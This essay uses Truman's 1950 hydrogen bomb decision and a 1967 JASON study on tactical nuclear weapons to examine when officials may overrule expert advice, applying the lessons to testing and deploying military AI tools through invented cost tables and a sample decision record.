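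In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of US nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, led the committee. It replied on 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

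The committee estimated a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, though only a test could prove that a design worked. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort at that time. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, because they thought its dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought a country that broke the pledge would eventually have to test its bomb, and that others would very probably detect the test.

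The majority opposed more than a crash programme. They wrote that the bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded under questioning in 1954 that this meant opposing the programme itself, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

The commission's chairman sent the advice to President Truman in November, along with the commissioners' own views. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) lists eleven technical premises that all five commissioners accepted, including that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the United States. The commissioners then split three to two against going ahead.

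The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with the majority, arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to advise him. He asked whether the Russians could build it, they nodded, and he said there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the meeting lasted seven minutes and that Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

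### Who had the right to decide?

Whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could kill millions of civilians, was a moral and political question, and training in physics gave no one the right to settle it. Truman, unlike Oppenheimer, had been elected. He also accepted responsibility publicly. His announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), begins by describing the country's defence as part of his responsibility as commander in chief.

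Voters can hold a president responsible for overruling his advisers only if they know that he did. The debate over the hydrogen bomb had been almost entirely secret, and Truman wanted to decide before it became public. His announcement did not mention that his scientific advisers had opposed the bomb. Winning an election also doesn't make a president better at judging whether a bomb will work. Truman's case for overruling his advisers was fairly strong on this point, because he accepted the technical estimates and rejected only the recommendation.

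The Joint Chiefs also complained that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by suggesting strategic policy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The commissioners had already told Truman that they felt their role "should be more than that of experts" because so much was at stake. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, admitted that he lacked special competence in such questions and doubted that even the wisest people could predict events.

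The complaint was fair about one part of the advice. Oppenheimer's majority hoped that American restraint would set an example, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson never heard a solid reason to expect the Soviet Union to follow it. But whether a distant country could detect a hydrogen bomb test was a question for physicists, and Fermi and Rabi had answered it. Bundy says there is no record that anyone asked them to say more. He thinks their idea could have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the United States had already detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside the country.

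Bundy concludes that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given but should have been given more. In Pielke's terms, the majority were advocates when Truman needed a broker. Officials who dismiss a recommendation because the experts went beyond their field may also discard a useful option.

Experts also disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, two prominent physicists, wanted to build it, so Truman would have gone against some experts whatever he decided. Such disagreement is a weaker reason to ignore advice than it seems, because people can disagree about a decision while agreeing on most of the facts, as the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission did.

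### Do advisers pay for being wrong?

Testers are rarely held responsible for the consequences of delay, so officials can reasonably suspect them of undervaluing speed. But if an official refuses more testing and the system fails, soldiers, benefit applicants or people in another country may suffer rather than the official.

Giving unwelcome advice can also badly damage an adviser's career. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing, dismissed that charge as irrelevant. But he also wrote that anyone advising on such matters should have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. A scientist who read that would have had good reason to recommend more weapons whatever the evidence showed.

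When advisers ignore the harm that delay would cause, officials can take a less drastic step than overruling them and ask for an estimate of that harm, including who would have to wait and what they would lose.

### Would the rival have built it anyway?

Truman's decision rested mainly on the race argument, that holding back is pointless or dangerous if a rival will go ahead regardless. The Soviet record partly supports him. Bundy found no evidence of hesitation in Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later said that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity, and would have gone ahead in either case, according to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*.

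But American speed made the Soviet Union hurry. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports from Soviet archives that the committee in charge of the bomb discussed its own programme within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February the government ordered work on two designs. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* finds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb anyway, but perhaps later.

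York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, estimated in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* how a later start on the hydrogen bomb would have affected the United States. He imagined that the country had kept improving its atomic bombs but had not started on the hydrogen bomb until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that used some fusion. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a much more powerful design in November 1955, as it did. The United States would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956, so it would have been at most about five months behind. It would also have had far more atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton type.

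York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because no American test would have shown its scientists that a better design existed. Later evidence supports only part of this. York suggested that Soviet scientists might have learned something from the fallout of the 1952 test, but according to Holloway, they learned nothing of interest from it. However, Goncharov writes that the 1954 test convinced them an effective design was possible, and they found one by April.

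Truman could not have known any of this in January 1950. York's estimate shows that following the advice would probably have been safe, but not that Truman was unreasonable to fear otherwise. As Bundy points out, a president who had held back and then seen an apparent Soviet breakthrough would also have suffered terrible political damage. That harm to the president is real, but it is different from a danger to the country.

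Anyone who uses the race argument for military AI should therefore say what a rival would gain from a lead of a few months, and whether the rival would speed up in response. A pledge like Fermi and Rabi's would be harder to monitor today. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, and that there is no accepted equivalent for AI.

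In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies do much of the development. In one model she describes, a technology race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and spending more on safety can increase the risk if it encourages a country to deploy immature systems sooner.

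### The Vietnam study

In spring 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that American forces in Vietnam occasionally "toss in a nuke" to keep the enemy uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson and three fellow members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, were appalled and decided to work out what would happen if American forces used small nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

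Dyson, Gomer and colleagues spent three person-months on *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967) and described almost all their conclusions as tentative. They considered only military targets in the war zone, to avoid "political and moral judgments" as far as possible.

The scientists estimated that replacing the existing air campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year, since each weapon would do the work of about 12 ordinary sorties. The weapons could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and 50,000 workers might reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. American forces were crowded into 14 bases, so if the Soviet Union or China supplied nuclear weapons to the other side, about 100 of them could practically destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. The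 scientists concluded that the United States would gain no decisive advantage from using nuclear weapons first and would suffer badly if the enemy responded in kind.

The study by Dyson and his colleagues may not have influenced the US decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They wrote that they were confirming a generally held opinion, so officials might have reached the same decision without them. No president overruled the study, so the case doesn't show what happens when one does.

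It is more useful as an example of advice that is hard to dismiss casually. An official who disagreed would have had to say which step was wrong, such as how quickly workers could clear a trail. In 1949, by contrast, an official could reject the majority's moral conclusion by having different values.

Politics had some influence on the JASON scientists' work, as Jasanoff would probably have expected. They chose the question because the remark had horrified them. They also included a short section on political effects, which they expected to be "uniformly bad" (Nautilus Institute, *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*). Leaving out the destruction of North Vietnam's civilian economy was partly a moral choice. But they stated these limits openly, so a reader who disagreed with their politics could still use their estimates.

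### When does waiting pay?

An example with invented figures shows how to weigh the losses from delay against those from failure. Suppose an AI tool would bring benefits worth 10 units a month, where a unit is any common measure of money or harm. Three months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

The delay causes a loss of 3 × 10 = 30 units. Testing lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, so on average it prevents 1 per cent of the loss a failure would cause. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a failure would cause a loss of more than 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 units.

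| Tool | Cost of a failure | Average saving from testing | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts office letters | 200 | 2 | 30 | Deploy now |
| Break-even case | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| Interprets nuclear warnings | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 30 | Wait |

Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater risk would be right for the office tool but badly wrong for the warning tool. Even if each month's delay to the warning tool did 100 times as much harm, waiting would still be better. A test of the office tool would also be worth doing if testers could achieve the same reduction in less than about six days.

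In practice, nobody knows the two percentages. If testing cut the risk only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, the break-even point would rise to 30,000 units. The hydrogen bomb shows how poor such estimates can be. Ten months after Oppenheimer's committee gave its odds, Los Alamos wrote in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that it was still "impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. According to Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017), the main American design at the time did not seem to work, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different one in spring 1951. The committee's prediction came true, but with a design its members had not foreseen.

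An official can sometimes choose well without good estimates. For the warning tool, waiting is the better choice if testing lowers the chance of disaster by more than 30 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.003 percentage points. The official could be very unsure of the true reduction and still be confident that it is larger than this.

Delaying a new tool may risk the same disaster that testing it is meant to prevent, so the size of the disaster alone can't justify waiting forever. Suppose the existing warning system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing the disaster, and the new tool would halve it. A three-month delay for testing would then add 0.0125 percentage points of risk. If the testing removed a full percentage point of risk, it would remove 80 times as much as the delay added, but if it removed only 0.01 points, the delay would do more harm than good.

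Averages are also a poor guide to harm that no one can undo. An office that sends a bad letter can apologise and fix the tool, but a government cannot undo a nuclear war. Smyth told Truman that a decision against the hydrogen bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Waiting is usually easier to reverse, though some opportunities disappear. Bundy argues that a ban on hydrogen bomb tests could have prevented the weapon only if it came before the first test. By the time the science administrator Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to seek one in early 1952, the programme already had too much momentum.

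A rival's response can move the break-even point in either direction. Suppose 8 of the 10 units a month come from being ahead of the rival. If the rival would hurry in response and catch up, those 8 units would disappear, so a three-month delay would lose only 6 units and the break-even point would fall to 600. But if the rival would press ahead regardless and exploit its lead, delay might lose 50 units a month, raising the break-even point to 15,000. Neither figure includes the chance that the rival's own hurried warning system gives a false alarm, which could be the worst outcome for both countries.

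### What an overruling should record

If officials may overrule experts about acceptable risk but need evidence to overrule them about facts, they should record which they did. The record should include the advice in the experts' own words, with any dissent, and the reason for departing from it. A named person should sign it, because the argument from accountability fails if nobody can tell who decided. Since the estimates will probably be wrong, it should also list what would make the government stop the deployment.

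Truman's announcement met some of these requirements. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the hypothetical model that drafts a commander's nightly intelligence summary.

| Entry | Truman's public statement, 1950 | Invented record for the drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Not mentioned | Testers found one invented troop movement in 60 drafts and asked for two more months |
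| Reason | Defence against "any possible aggressor" | Tired analysts are missing real warnings, and two people will check every draft |
| Person responsible | Truman | The commander, by name |
| Condition for stopping | A satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy | Another invented movement reaches the commander, or testing is unfinished by 1 June |

Truman's stopping condition was genuine but unlikely to be met, since the Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected the American plan for international control. It also did not depend on what the scientists might discover. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a policy review that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes a warning that a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible might prejudge the more fundamental decisions that followed. Acheson expected a successful test to lead quickly to production.

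A trial of an AI tool can create the same momentum. If the analysts stop writing their own summaries during the trial, the commander may have no working alternative on 1 June. The command should keep the old method working until the testers finish, and give someone the power to switch back to it.

Writing all this down takes time, but the record can be short. The recommendations that Truman approved filled only two pages. If officials fear that an enemy or a newspaper will get hold of the record of a secret decision, they can keep the record secret too, as long as an inspector general or a congressional committee can read it.

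The record should also say what would make the original advice outdated. Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after the 1951 breakthrough showed that the bomb would work, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. If the testers finish early and find that the drafting model is safer than they feared, the commander should be able to stop paying two people to check every draft.
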